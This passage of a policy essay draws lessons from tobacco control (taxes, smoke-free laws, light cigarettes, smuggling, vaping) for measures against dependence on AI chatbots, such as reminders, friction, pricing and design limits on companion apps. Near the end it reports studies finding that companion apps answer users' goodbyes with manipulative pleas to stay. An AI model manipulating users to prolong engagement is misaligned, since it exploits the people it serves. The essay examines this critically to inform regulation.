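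The warnings about catastrophe may well be sincere and still be convenient. A company can fear a disaster in ten years while overlooking what its product does to a tenant today. The lawsuits may also make companies less open. If every admission becomes evidence, their lawyers will advise them to stop making admissions and commissioning studies. Kessler found that tobacco companies' lawyers had supervised research partly to keep it secret.

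### Liability without bad intent

A court can hold a company liable even if nobody there meant any harm. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and under strict product liability it may have to pay for harm caused by a defect however careful it was. Florida has made both kinds of claim against OpenAI. The lack of harmful intent is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems, but a plaintiff who has become dependent on a good chatbot faces several others.

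She would have to show that the product was defective. In 1965 a group of American lawyers wrote, in influential rules on defective goods, that good tobacco was not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking might be harmful. Under those rules, cigarettes that worked as buyers expected were not defective. A judge could easily take the same view of the tenant's chatbot, which answers every letter correctly.

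Many courts now ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design. There may be one for students, since a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm to learning in Bastani's trial. The tenant is a harder case because she wants a finished letter, and a chatbot that gave her hints wouldn't write it for her.

She would also have to prove that the chatbot caused her loss. Civil courts generally require proof that the product more likely than not caused the harm. By the earlier formula, this means that *R*, the factor by which a product multiplies the risk, must be more than 2. *R* was about 7 for lung cancer even among light smokers, but only 1.2 in the example of the official letters.

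Among 10 million chatbot users, 2.4 million would misread a letter, 400,000 of them because of the chatbot. If all 2.4 million sued, every one of them could lose, because each has only a one-in-six chance of having been harmed by the chatbot. A government that had to rehouse some of these people could instead claim for the total, as Florida's 1994 law allowed for smokers. It would not need to know which people the chatbot had harmed, but it would need a reliable estimate of *R*, which nobody has for AI.

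Gradual disempowerment is even harder to bring before a court. In the earlier example of 100 people who adopt an AI tool, everyone ended up worse off, but nobody was careless or dishonest. A translator who loses customers to a faster competitor suffers a real loss, but fair competition is not a legal wrong in a market economy. Australians could recover their welfare payments because the government had broken the law, but the tenant's neighbour receives polite, lawful refusals, and no law entitles him to deal with a clerk who might have made an exception.

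People can be responsible for changing something even if they are not to blame for it. No individual driver was at fault for the lead in city air, but governments still took lead out of petrol. The housing office belongs to a city with an elected council, which can decide at any time that a person must hear appeals. The neighbour cannot sue the councillors for buying an efficient system, but he can vote against them, and that will influence them as long as they need his vote.

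## How tobacco control changed what smokers wanted

Politicians had reason to fear that smokers would vote against them for raising cigarette prices or making people smoke outside. Governments in rich countries eventually did so anyway, and spent decades making cigarettes more expensive and less convenient to smoke while leaving them on sale. Many smokers came to support the restrictions.

### Information and warnings

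Information works on people who would smoke less if they knew the risks. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that this information had cut American cigarette consumption per person by about a third by the mid-1970s.

From 1967, American regulators required television stations that ran cigarette advertisements to give free time to messages against smoking, roughly one for every three advertisements. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7% in three years. In January 1971 a new law took cigarette advertisements off the air, so stations no longer had to run the messages for free, and consumption rose slightly for a few years. The messages had probably reduced smoking more than the advertisements increased it, although much else changed in those years.

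Nearly all adult smokers now know that cigarettes kill, but a warning on the packet can still matter because it reminds them just as they reach for one. Noel Brewer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,149 American smokers to have either pictures of the damage or only text warnings on their packs for four weeks. Of the smokers with pictures, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with only text. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had gone at least a week without smoking, compared with 3.8% of the text group. The pictures hardly changed what smokers believed about the risks, but made them think about the harm more often.

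### Taxes

A young smoker pays tax whenever she buys cigarettes, decades before any illness. Economists summarise smokers' response to higher prices as a price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for each 1% rise in price. *The Economics of Tobacco and Tobacco Control*, a 2016 review by the US National Cancer Institute and the World Health Organization (WHO), found that estimates for rich countries cluster around −0.4.

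Suppose a country sells 100 million packs a year at $8 each, including $3 in tax. If the government adds $2 and shops pass it on in full, the price rises by 25%. Sales fall by 25 × 0.4 = 10%, to 90 million packs. Tax revenue rises from $300 million to $450 million, because the government now collects $5 a pack. About half of the fall comes from people who quit or never start, and the rest from people who smoke less. If 20% of adults smoked before the increase, about 19% would smoke afterwards.

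Few health measures raise money the way a tobacco tax does, which helps explain why finance ministries supported it. Young people and poorer smokers generally respond to prices more than others do. But a poor smoker who keeps smoking pays a larger share of her income in tax than a rich smoker does.

### Advertising bans, age limits and help with quitting

Advertisements attract new smokers and make the habit look ordinary to everyone else. Saffer and Chaloupka (2000) compared 22 rich countries between 1970 and 1992 and estimated that a ban covering almost all advertising cut consumption by about 6%. Partial bans did little or nothing, because companies moved their spending to whatever was still legal. When cigarette advertising was banned on American television, they bought billboards and sponsored sport. The comparison is imperfect, because a public that accepts a full ban may already be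 turning against cigarettes.

Age limits matter because most smokers start young. In 2005 Needham, a town near Boston, stopped shops from selling tobacco to anyone under 21, while the limit in surrounding towns was 18. The share of Needham's high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 13% in 2006 to 7% in 2010, while in 16 nearby communities it fell from 15% to 12%. The higher limit may therefore account for about three percentage points of Needham's six-point drop, even though teenagers could go to the next town for cigarettes. The comparison is fair, but results from a single town are weak evidence.

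Treatments help people who have already decided to stop. According to a 2023 review by Nicola Lindson and colleagues, about 6 in 100 people who try to quit without medication succeed for at least six months. About 9 in 100 succeed with a nicotine patch, and about 14 with varenicline, a drug that eases craving and makes cigarettes less rewarding by partly activating the brain's nicotine receptors. Even the best treatments don't work for most people who try them, and many smokers never use one.

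### Ireland's pubs

Smoke-free rules began in places that non-smokers could not easily leave. The US Congress banned smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours in 1988 and on nearly all other domestic flights in 1990. In March 2004, Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all enclosed workplaces, including pubs, to protect workers from second-hand smoke.

*Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support* (Fong, Hyland and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey by the International Tobacco Control Project, which tracks smokers in many countries. Interviewers telephoned 769 Irish smokers shortly before the law took effect and again eight to nine months afterwards. They also interviewed 416 smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such law at the time.

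| Place | Smoking reported there, before | Smoking reported there, after | Smokers who wanted a total ban there, before | Smokers who wanted a total ban there, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 62% | 14% | 43% | 67% |
| Restaurants | 85% | 3% | 45% | 77% |
| Pubs and bars | 98% | 5% | 13% | 46% |

After the law, 83% of the Irish smokers called it a good or very good thing. Fewer than half wanted a total ban in pubs, so many evidently approved of the law as a whole but would have made an exception for pubs.

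Smokers who hated the law may have been less willing to give a second interview. The ITC Project's *Ireland* lists 1,071 smokers in the first round, so about 300 are missing from the comparison. If all of them had opposed a ban in pubs, support would still have been about 33%, well above the original 13%. Smokers may also have told the interviewers what sounded respectable, but they could have done so in the first round too. The Irish Times' *Three times as many smokers support ban* notes that an Irish anti-tobacco institute and Cancer Research UK partly paid for the research.

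About 46% of the smokers said the law had made them more likely to quit, and 80% of those who had quit said it had helped. People are poor judges of why they quit, so studies that count cigarettes are better evidence. Fichtenberg and Glantz (2002) reviewed 26 studies of smoke-free workplaces and found that the share of workers who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower with a total ban. Workers who still smoked smoked about three fewer cigarettes a day. Other researchers have linked smoke-free laws to better heart health and fewer premature births, according to *Assessing public support for extending smoke-free policies beyond enclosed public places*.

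Irish smokers seem to have smoked less at home after the ban, although critics had expected them to make up for it by smoking more there, where their children would breathe the smoke. Cancer Research UK's *Irish smokefree law has reduced smoking in the home* (2007) reports on almost 2,000 smokers in Ireland and the UK. The Irish smokers were still drinking as much in pubs as the British. Fong and colleagues also found that more Irish smokers had banned smoking in their own homes, which no law required.

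### Why smokers changed their minds

One possible reason is that the law removed cues, such as the smell of someone else's smoke. In a smoke-free pub a smoker may crave a cigarette less often, so the ban bothers her less than she had feared.

Norms changed as well. Before the law, people bothered by smoke risked seeming rude if they asked a smoker to stop, but afterwards the smoker seemed rude. People learn what is acceptable partly by watching others, and in 2005 they saw almost nobody smoking in Irish pubs.

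The law may also have come as a relief, because a present-biased smoker can't cancel it the way she can break a promise to herself, and she doesn't have to explain to her friends why she isn't smoking. Odermatt and Stutzer's finding that bans raised life satisfaction among smokers who wanted to quit fits this explanation.

French surveys help separate these explanations. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France’s Indoor Smoke-Free Law* found that smokers' support for smoke-free workplaces rose from 41.5% before the law to 54.3% about a year later and 68.5% after five years. Among non-smokers, who have no craving to escape, support rose from 52.9% to 73.4% over the same period. If whatever persuaded non-smokers affected smokers equally, it accounts for about 20 points of the smokers' 27-point rise, leaving only 6 or 7 for relief, weaker cues and anything else specific to smokers.

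Experience of the rule may well explain most of the change in attitudes. *Lessons from an Evaluation of a Provincial-Level Smoking Control Policy in Shanghai* found that staff support for a total smoking ban in workplaces rose from 75.8% to 87.3% after a new law. Support rose most in hotels, which had hardly any rules before, and did not change significantly in hospitals, which already had them. But hospital staff were already strongly in favour, so their support had less room to grow.

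A less flattering explanation is that people come to accept what they can't change. The psychologist Kristin Laurin (2018) questioned smokers in Ontario before and after the province banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. After the ban took effect, they remembered smoking less in those places than they had originally reported. In San Francisco, she found that people viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably as soon as it began, before they could have learned much from it.

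If Irish smokers were only resigned to the law, their approval does not show that they had wanted a limit all along. But resignation cannot easily explain why some of them made new rules for their own homes. Results elsewhere were also less uniform than we would expect if people approved of whatever law was in force. *Correlates of the support for smoke-free policies among smokers* reports that support rose in Ireland and France but varied in the UK, Germany and the Netherlands. Dutch and German rules exempted some pubs, so many smokers there never experienced a smoke-free pub.

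### Denormalisation and the smokers who remained

Denormalisation happens when people stop treating a habit as ordinary and socially expected. Some governments pursued it openly. *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers* quotes the Scottish government's hope in 2004 that Scots would reject smoking as "an outdated and unfashionable practice".

The change can continue without new laws once it has begun, because each person who quits makes smoking a little less normal for everyone they know. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler (2008) traced this through the social ties of 12,067 people in a long-running health study in Massachusetts. People whose husband or wife quit became 67% less likely to smoke, and groups of friends and relatives tended to quit at about the same time. Some of this would have happened without any influence between them, because friends often resemble each other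 and see the same advertisements.

Christakis and Fowler also found that people who kept smoking gradually moved to the edges of their social networks. The people who still smoked were increasingly likely to be poor. In 2021, about 31% of American adults whose highest qualification was a high school equivalency certificate smoked, compared with about 3% of those with a graduate degree. Contempt for smoking can therefore easily become contempt for people who already have little money or respect.

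WHO stopped hiring smokers in 2005, and some American employers have done the same. Alison Chapple and colleagues (2004) interviewed 45 people with lung cancer in Britain. Many felt that others blamed them for their disease, including some who had quit long before or had never smoked, and a few hid the diagnosis. Smokers who expect a lecture may also put off seeing a doctor who could help them quit.

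The ethicist Ronald Bayer has argued that some stigma may be justified if it saves enough smokers from disease. The legal scholar Scott Burris objected that stigma is cruel and that governments have other ways to discourage smoking. Ireland's law supports Burris to some extent, because it applied to people whatever their job and did not depend on portraying smokers as dirty. But denormalisation without any stigma is hard to imagine, since people who come to dislike a habit usually think a little less of those who keep it.

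### Light cigarettes

The first attempt to make smoking safer failed, and researchers took decades to establish this. Filtered cigarettes rose from less than 1% of American sales in 1950 to more than half by 1960. Manufacturers later sold "light" brands with less tar, the sticky residue of smoke that contains many of its carcinogens. Health officials in the United States and Britain encouraged smokers who could not quit to switch to them, reasonably assuming that less tar would mean less cancer.

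Nicotine ratings relied on a machine that took a two-second puff once a minute. Light cigarettes had tiny holes around the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke that reached the machine. But smokers wanted their usual dose of nicotine, so they puffed harder and more often, inhaled more deeply, and often covered the holes with their fingers or lips. A brand that delivered half as much nicotine to the machine could deliver nearly the usual amount to a person.

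In 1983 Neal Benowitz and colleagues measured cotinine in the blood of 272 smokers and found that it barely correlated with the nicotine yield of their brand. Jeffrey Harris and colleagues (2004) used records on more than 900,000 American adults and found that smokers of very low-tar cigarettes had the same risk of dying from lung cancer as smokers of medium-tar ones. Only smokers of unfiltered, high-tar cigarettes had a higher risk.

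Light cigarettes may have done more damage than this comparison suggests, because some smokers switched to them instead of quitting. American law has banned the words "light", "mild" and "low" on cigarette packets since 2010. Health officials could have prevented much of the confusion by testing smokers' blood before recommending the switch.

### High taxes and smuggling in Australia

The worked tax example assumed that smokers could buy only taxed cigarettes, but smokers in Australia can also buy illegal ones. The government raised its tobacco excise by at least 12% a year from 2013 to 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s nicotine use soars 40% on black market cigarettes*. A pack of a leading brand now costs between A$40 and A$60, and an illegal pack can cost less than half as much.

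The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Household consumption of illicit tobacco and nicotine products* (2026) estimates that legal tobacco prices almost tripled after December 2016. For a change that large, the elasticity is applied as an exponent, so sales should have fallen to about 3^(−0.4) = 0.64 of their earlier level, a drop of 36%, or less after allowing for inflation. Legal sales instead fell by more than two-thirds between 2017 and 2025. Total nicotine consumption rose by almost 40%, while the population grew by 14%. The illegal share rose from 12% to 80%.

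The bureau's statisticians based this estimate on sewage from 60 treatment plants, which serve about 60% of the population. Laboratories measured nicotine byproducts in the samples. The statisticians then used sales and tax records to estimate how much came from legal tobacco and treated most of the rest as illicit. The bureau calls the figures experimental. The tests also cannot distinguish nicotine from cigarettes, vapes and patches, and the 80% covers all of these. On a narrower definition that matches an earlier official report, the bureau's figure for 2024–25 is 69%. The Australian Institute of Criminology put it at about 55% for the same year, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Illicit Tobacco Costs Australia $6.8B, Report Says* (2026).

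Criminal gangs compete violently for this market. *Australia Tried To Tax Smoking Out of Existence* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, cites an official count of more than 200 firebombings and at least three killings since 2023. In one case, attackers killed a 27-year-old woman in Melbourne after mistaking her for someone else. Excise revenue has also fallen, from about A$16 billion in 2019–20 to A$8 billion in 2024–25, according to an opposition report (Tobacco Reporter's *Australian Party Calls for 80% Tobacco Tax Cut* (2026)).

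Australian survey results nevertheless suggest a large fall in smoking. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Daily smoking rates have fallen over the past 20 years* reports that 5.6% of people aged 14 and over smoked daily in 2025, down from 8.3% in 2022–23 and 19.5% in 2001. The share who had used any nicotine product in the past year also fell. Simon Chapman, a veteran Australian tobacco-control researcher, defends the survey on the grounds that the sewage figures cannot show whether more people are smoking or the remaining smokers are smoking more.

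That is correct, but smokers probably underreported illicit tobacco in the survey. Only 34% reported using it recently. Even if they bought nothing else, they would have to smoke more than four times as much as other smokers for illicit tobacco to make up 69% of consumption. Some smokers probably hid their use, and others may not have known, since 57% of those who bought illegal branded cigarettes got them from an ordinary tobacconist. People willing to hide illicit purchases may also have denied smoking at all. Daily smoking has very likely fallen since 2001, but perhaps by less than the survey suggests.

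Australia's opposition task force wants to cut the tobacco excise by up to 80%, but the government rejected a similar proposal in August in favour of stronger enforcement (The Straits Times, *Australia rejects far-right call to slash cigarette taxes by 75%*, 2026). A large cut would narrow the price gap between legal and illegal cigarettes, but it would make legal cigarettes cheap again, and smugglers could lower their prices too. By November the authorities had closed 1,300 shops, and their central estimate of the illegal market had fallen from 5,972 tonnes to 5,893, though the true figure could be much lower (Head Topics, *Australia's Illicit Tobacco Market Shrinks After Years of Growth, Government Data Shows*).

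Britain also taxes cigarettes heavily, but its official figures show a large fall in illicit smoking. According to Tobacco Reporter's *ASH Report Challenges UK’s Illicit Tobacco Market Numbers* (2026), the charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) calculates that smokers there smoked 15.1 billion illicit cigarettes in 2000 and 1.9 billion in 2024–25, although prices more than tripled. From 2000, the government bought scanners for its ports, hired more customs officers and pressed manufacturers to stop supplying smugglers. If the figures are right, high taxes need not create a black market as large as Australia's.

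The tax authority says that 12% of cigarettes smoked in the UK are illicit, whereas a study for Philip Morris puts the figure at 45%, which includes cigarettes people bought legally abroad. *Legal tobacco sales halve in four years as black market booms*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, notes that legal sales fell by about half between 2021 and 2025, much faster than the number of smokers. The institute is a free-market think tank that has taken money from tobacco companies, but the discrepancy is real. Unless each smoker now smokes much less, untaxed cigarettes must account for much of the difference, and 12% is too low. The statistics regulator has begun reviewing the official estimates.

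### Whether vaping replaces smoking

Vapes deliver nicotine without burning tobacco, so they expose people to far fewer of the substances that cause cancer. Peter Hajek and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 886 British smokers who wanted to quit to vapes or to products such as patches and gum. After a year, 18% of the vaping group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of the other group. But 80% of the successful quitters in the vaping group were still vaping, while only 9% of those in the other group were still using their assigned products. Vaping had removed most of the danger for those who kept using it but left them dependent, so whether it counts as a success depends on whether the aim is to prevent disease or to end dependence.

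The dispute is mainly about young people who have never smoked. A WHO official quoted in Medical Dialogues' *WHO Report Reveals* says that vapes are "hooking kids on nicotine earlier". Many studies have found that teenagers who vape are several times as likely to smoke later as those who don't. Vaping may not be the cause, because the teenagers drawn to it may be the ones who would have smoked anyway. Fisher made a similar objection to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer.

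National trends do not suggest that vaping has created many smokers. The share of American high school students who smoked fell from about 16% in 2011 to about 2% in 2023, while vaping first spread and then declined. But more than a quarter of high school students vaped in 2019, far more than had recently smoked, so vaping clearly introduced new users to nicotine.

Australia restricted vapes to pharmacies in 2024. Surveys so far show no sign that this sent young people back to cigarettes, as opponents warned it would. Quit's *90% of young people have never smoked* (2026) reports that the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who vaped fell from 20.6% in 2022–23 to 14.0% in 2025, while the share who had never smoked rose from 83.4% to 90.0%. But most of the fall in vaping was among occasional users. Daily vaping in this age group only dropped from 9.3% to 8.3%, so the restriction has had little effect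 on the people who are probably most attached to vaping.

### Tobacco in 2026

The world had 1.38 billion tobacco users in 2000 and 1.2 billion in 2024, according to WHO (2025). Since 2010 the number has fallen by 120 million, or about 9%. Because the population grew, the share of people who use tobacco fell further, by 27%. Governments had aimed for a 30% reduction by 2025, and PAHO's *WHO tobacco trends report* says they missed the target by 50 million users. More than four in five users are men. BMJ Group's *Tobacco industry “fighting back” with new nicotine products, WHO warns* reports that over 100 million people now vape.

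Some governments have begun to phase out cigarette sales by year of birth. From 1 January 2027, it will be illegal in the UK to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old they are (UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law*, 2026). Adults who buy tobacco for someone covered by the ban will also commit an offence (NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco*).

The law does not punish anyone for smoking or possessing tobacco. Black Enterprise's *The UK Aims To Create A Smoke-Free Generation With New Legislation* reports that opponents still complain of a "permanent class of second-class citizens". They have a point about equal treatment, but the law spares people who already depend on cigarettes and restricts those who mostly have not started. Vapes remain legal for adults, to help smokers quit.

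In November 2025 the Maldives became the first country to bring a generational ban into force, barring anyone born from 2007 onwards, including tourists, from buying or using tobacco. New Zealand passed a similar law in 2022, which would also have removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes and cut the number of shops selling them by about 90%. A new government repealed it in early 2024, before those measures took effect. Its finance minister had said the revenue from continued sales would help pay for tax cuts. No country has had a generational ban long enough to show whether it works.

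### Effects that nobody can separate

Smoking declined slowly even in countries that succeeded in reducing it. American adult smoking fell from about 42% in 1965 to 14% in 2018, or roughly half a percentage point a year. Australia's daily smoking rate has fallen at about the same pace since 2001.

The measures also overlapped. Australia introduced plain packets in December 2012 and enlarged the picture warnings on them at the same time. An official review estimated that the smoking rate fell by 2.2 percentage points over roughly the next three years, and attributed 0.55 points of that to the packaging changes. It could not separate the effect of the plain packets from that of the larger pictures.

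Smoking in Brazil roughly halved between 1989 and 2008, and David Levy and colleagues (2012) estimated how much each government policy contributed. In their computer model, higher prices accounted for almost half of the effect of government policy, and smoke-free laws and advertising restrictions for about 14% each. But they took the effect size for each measure from earlier research, so these shares largely reflect those figures.

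Even with a better model, the effects of each measure would be hard to separate, because the measures reinforced each other. In California, a cigarette tax paid for television campaigns from 1990, and the campaigns made voters more willing to accept smoke-free restaurants. A smoker who decided to quit because of the tax then found it easier in a restaurant where nobody else was smoking. Legislators rarely banned smoking anywhere until many people already disliked it, and the bans then led more people to dislike it.

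## Choosing measures against dependence on AI

Governments could regulate cigarettes clumsily without doing much harm. If a tax reduced smoking more than it needed to, some people lost a pleasure and some shops lost sales, but no school or hospital worked any worse. A country would lose much more by giving up AI than by giving up cigarettes. The translator would get through half as many documents, some doctors would miss growths that they now find, and the tenant would go back to dreading her post.

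Measures against dependence on AI therefore have to target a particular kind of use. Suppose a woman spends 100 hours a month with a chatbot. Ninety-five of them each bring her 1 unit of benefit, and the other five, mostly after midnight, each do 8 units of harm through lost sleep and neglected friends. Her net benefit is 95 − 40 = 55. A tax that halved all her use evenly would reduce it to 27.5. Blocking the chatbot late at night would raise it to 90, even if she lost five good hours along with the five bad ones. With smoking, even a measure that reduces all use evenly does some good, because nearly every cigarette adds to the damage.

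### What to protect

The number of hours someone spends with a chatbot is a poor guide to whether the habit is a problem. A translator may work with one all day and need no help, while a teenager who spends forty minutes a night asking one whether his friends secretly hate him may need a lot. A better aim than cutting hours is for people to use chatbots about as much as they planned to and be able to stop when they want to.

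A profession can't preserve every skill, and it can easily misjudge which ones its members need in order to check the machine or work without it. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off much of the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. An airline that made its pilots practise only hand-flying would neglect these weaker skills.

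For society, whether tenants can still change a housing office's decisions matters more than how much AI the office uses. A city could automate every letter and still keep an official with the time to read appeals and the authority to reverse decisions. The European Union's data protection law has provided a similar safeguard since 2018. When a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can usually contest it and ask for a human to review it.

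An official assigned to oversee an algorithm may simply approve its decisions. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. An official who has never decided a case without software is badly placed to overrule it, so a city that wants to protect its tenants' influence also has to make sure its staff can decide cases on their own.

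### Reminders

Most of the early rules rely on reminders. California's SB 243 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025), in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that respond like humans and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. The company must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide and to refer users at risk to crisis services. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must show a notice at least every three hours of continuing conversation, suggesting a break and repeating that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

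An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an earlier, stronger version of the bill, which required reminders for every user. It also required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, which are part of what keeps gamblers at slot machines, and from encouraging people to use them more. The final law doesn't require steps against either practice.

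China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply the reminder to adults as well. Companies must remind every user of the time after every two hours of continuous use, according to a full translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). (Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), gives the impression that only users who seem dependent get this reminder.) When a user shows signs of dependence, the company must also display a conspicuous notice that AI is producing the conversation.

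A chatbot reminder can't cite an established disease, as the picture warnings on cigarette packs do. It tells people that they are talking to a machine, which nearly all of them know, or that two hours have passed. Most use also ends before the reminder appears. The tenant finishes her letter in two minutes, and someone who confides in a chatbot for 20 minutes ten times a day never sees the reminder, despite spending over three hours on it.

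There seems to be no published trial of these reminders over months of ordinary chatbot use, so the nearest evidence comes from gambling. Michael Auer and colleagues (2014) studied an online slot machine that began to show players a message after 1,000 games in a row. Five players stopped at that point before the change and 45 did afterwards, which was still fewer than 1% of those who got that far. The rest clicked the message away, and chatbot users will probably do the same.

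A short delay with an easy chance to turn back may work better. David Grüning and colleagues (2023) followed 280 people who had installed one sec, a phone app that makes them wait a few seconds before opening an app such as Instagram and then asks whether they still want to. They turned back 36% of the time, and by the sixth week they tried to open such apps 37% less often than in the first. The study had no control group, and the participants had chosen to install one sec, so it would probably do less for other people. In a follow-up experiment, the offer to turn back mattered most, and a message asking people to reflect added little.

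### Friction and study modes

Adrian Wallbank, who works on teaching at Oxford Brookes University, also doubts that warnings will change much. In *‘If you like, I can….?’* (2026), he notes that chatbots tend to end an answer by offering to do more, and he wants students to learn to recognise these offers as nudges. He would also make students pause during their work and either justify using more AI or continue without it.

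Wallbank reports no trial of his proposal, but an earlier experiment supports part of it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) gave 199 people decisions to make about nutrition, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it, and these people followed fewer of the wrong suggestions. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

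A company that sells such a design therefore has to persuade people to choose something they like less, or let them turn it off. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks questions and gives hints, but students can leave it whenever they like. Hints protected the students in Bastani's trial, but those students couldn't switch to the version that gave answers.

A student using study mode at home might read one hint, lose patience and paste the question into an ordinary chat. She would learn no more than before, but her parents would see that she uses study mode and feel reassured, as smokers were by light cigarettes. Because hours spent in study mode don't show whether students have learned, researchers should let students use it at home, with other chatbots available, and test them weeks later without AI.

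### Prices

A cigarette tax works partly because smokers pay it on every pack. Most people use chatbots free or for a flat monthly fee, so a higher subscription price gives nobody a reason to end a session sooner. It would mainly drive away casual users, since half of the Americans in the Stanford survey placed little value on such tools, while the people most attached to them would probably stay.

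A tax on every message would affect people at the right moment, but a translator who uses AI for work sends far more messages than a lonely man who talks to a chatbot for an hour in the evening. She would pay most of the tax, although her use needs no correction.

Prices suit the collective trap better, because there the harm falls on other people. In the earlier example, each of 100 people gained 10 by adopting a tool and harmed the others by 19.8 in total. With a charge of 19.8, nobody would adopt it, and everyone would be 9.8 better off than if they all had. If each adopter harmed every other person by only 0.05, the right charge would be 4.95, and everyone would rightly adopt the tool. A charge of 19.8 would then deprive each person of a gain of about 5, so a government would have to measure the harm before setting the charge.

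Governments could start by taxing labour and software more equally. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and, after the 2017 tax cuts, equipment and software at about 5%. A firm may therefore replace a clerk with a program even if the program would save nothing before tax. Narrowing the gap would prevent some of these replacements without anyone deciding which uses of AI are harmful. It would not prevent replacements where the program is much cheaper even before tax.

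### Places and tasks without AI

Smoke-free pubs protected bar staff and made it easier for smokers not to light up. Banning AI from a room mainly protects people from having to compete with those who use it. A student who avoids AI at home may fall behind classmates who use it, but she is at no disadvantage in a supervised exam where nobody can.

Schools already restrict phones in a similar way. In July 2026, California's school administrators began enforcing a law that limits or bans smartphones during the school day, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) studied a ban in Florida and found slightly higher test scores in its second year, after a rise in suspensions in the first. Irish smokers seem to have smoked less at home after the pub ban, but nobody knows whether pupils who spend the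 school day without AI do more of their homework themselves.

In some jobs, people could set aside tasks, rather than rooms, for working without AI. American aviation regulators have encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. For doctors, this kind of practice has a downside, as an example with invented figures can show.

Suppose the doctors at a clinic find lesions in 29% of examinations when they use AI. Without it, they find lesions in 25% if they have kept up their skills and in 21% if they haven't. The AI is down 2% of the time.

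If the doctors use AI whenever it is working, their skills fade, and 1,000 examinations produce 980 × 0.29 + 20 × 0.21 = 288.4 finds. If the clinic reserves a further 10% of examinations for unaided practice, the doctors keep their skills, and the total is 880 × 0.29 + 120 × 0.25 = 285.2. Practice therefore reduces the total by 3.2 finds, because the 100 practice examinations lose 4 and the doctors' better work while the AI is down recovers only 0.8.

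With these figures, breakdowns alone justify practice only if it takes up a smaller share of examinations than they do. Reserving 10% of examinations for practice would be justified only if the AI were down more than 10% of the time. Otherwise, practice would need another justification, and the best candidate is that it maintains the doctors' ability to check the AI.

The calculation assumes that doctors who are out of practice find as much with AI as practised ones. But the AI only marks suspicious spots, and a doctor still has to judge them and notice what it has missed. If fading skills lowered the rate with AI from 29% to 28.6%, the clinic without practice would find 980 × 0.286 + 20 × 0.21 = 284.5 lesions, slightly fewer than the clinic with it. By the earlier formula, a study would need about 200,000 examinations in each group to detect so small a drop, so the clinic will have to decide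 without knowing whether it occurs.

It could also make practice less risky for patients. Patients in the examinations reserved for practice without AI run a higher risk of a missed finding so that later patients can benefit, and some would refuse if asked. Doctors could instead practise on recordings, or examine each stretch of bowel unaided before the AI shows its marks. That would take a few more minutes but need not reduce what they find. It is unknown whether it would maintain their skills as well as working without AI.

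### Age limits and limits on design

American legislators have concentrated on children. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, it replaces SB 243's duties towards minors, and its text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). New York followed on 28 October with a law that Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) describes.

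| Rule | Main limits on dependence | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | For all users, no pandering that induces emotional dependence and harms real relationships, and no prolonging a conversation after a user asks to leave. For minors, no virtual partners or relatives, and parental consent for other human-like services under 14 | 15 July 2026 |
| New York's S9051B | For minors, no flattery, emotional appeals, or claims to be human or to have a relationship with the user | 1 January 2027 |
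| California's Adam's Law | For minors, one hour a session and two hours a day unless a parent changes this, no notifications by default, and reasonable measures against excessive flattery, romance and discouraging breaks | Mostly 1 July 2027 |

California's old three-hour reminder appears to lapse in January 2027, six months before most of the new duties begin. Once those duties begin, penalties can reach $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. China's maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a trivial amount for a large company, but its regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service.

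Time limits have a poor record. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no sign that heavy gaming became less common, though their data did not separate children from adults. Many Australian teenagers still use social media despite a ban for under-16s. Newsom gives teenagers' evasion of the ban as a reason to regulate addictive features instead, in CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*.

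Limits on design look more promising, because a company can make a chatbot easier to leave without making it less useful. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps and found that roughly two in five drew a manipulative reply, such as a plea to stay. In their experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger kept people talking more than enjoyment did, so users would lose little under China's rule on leaving.

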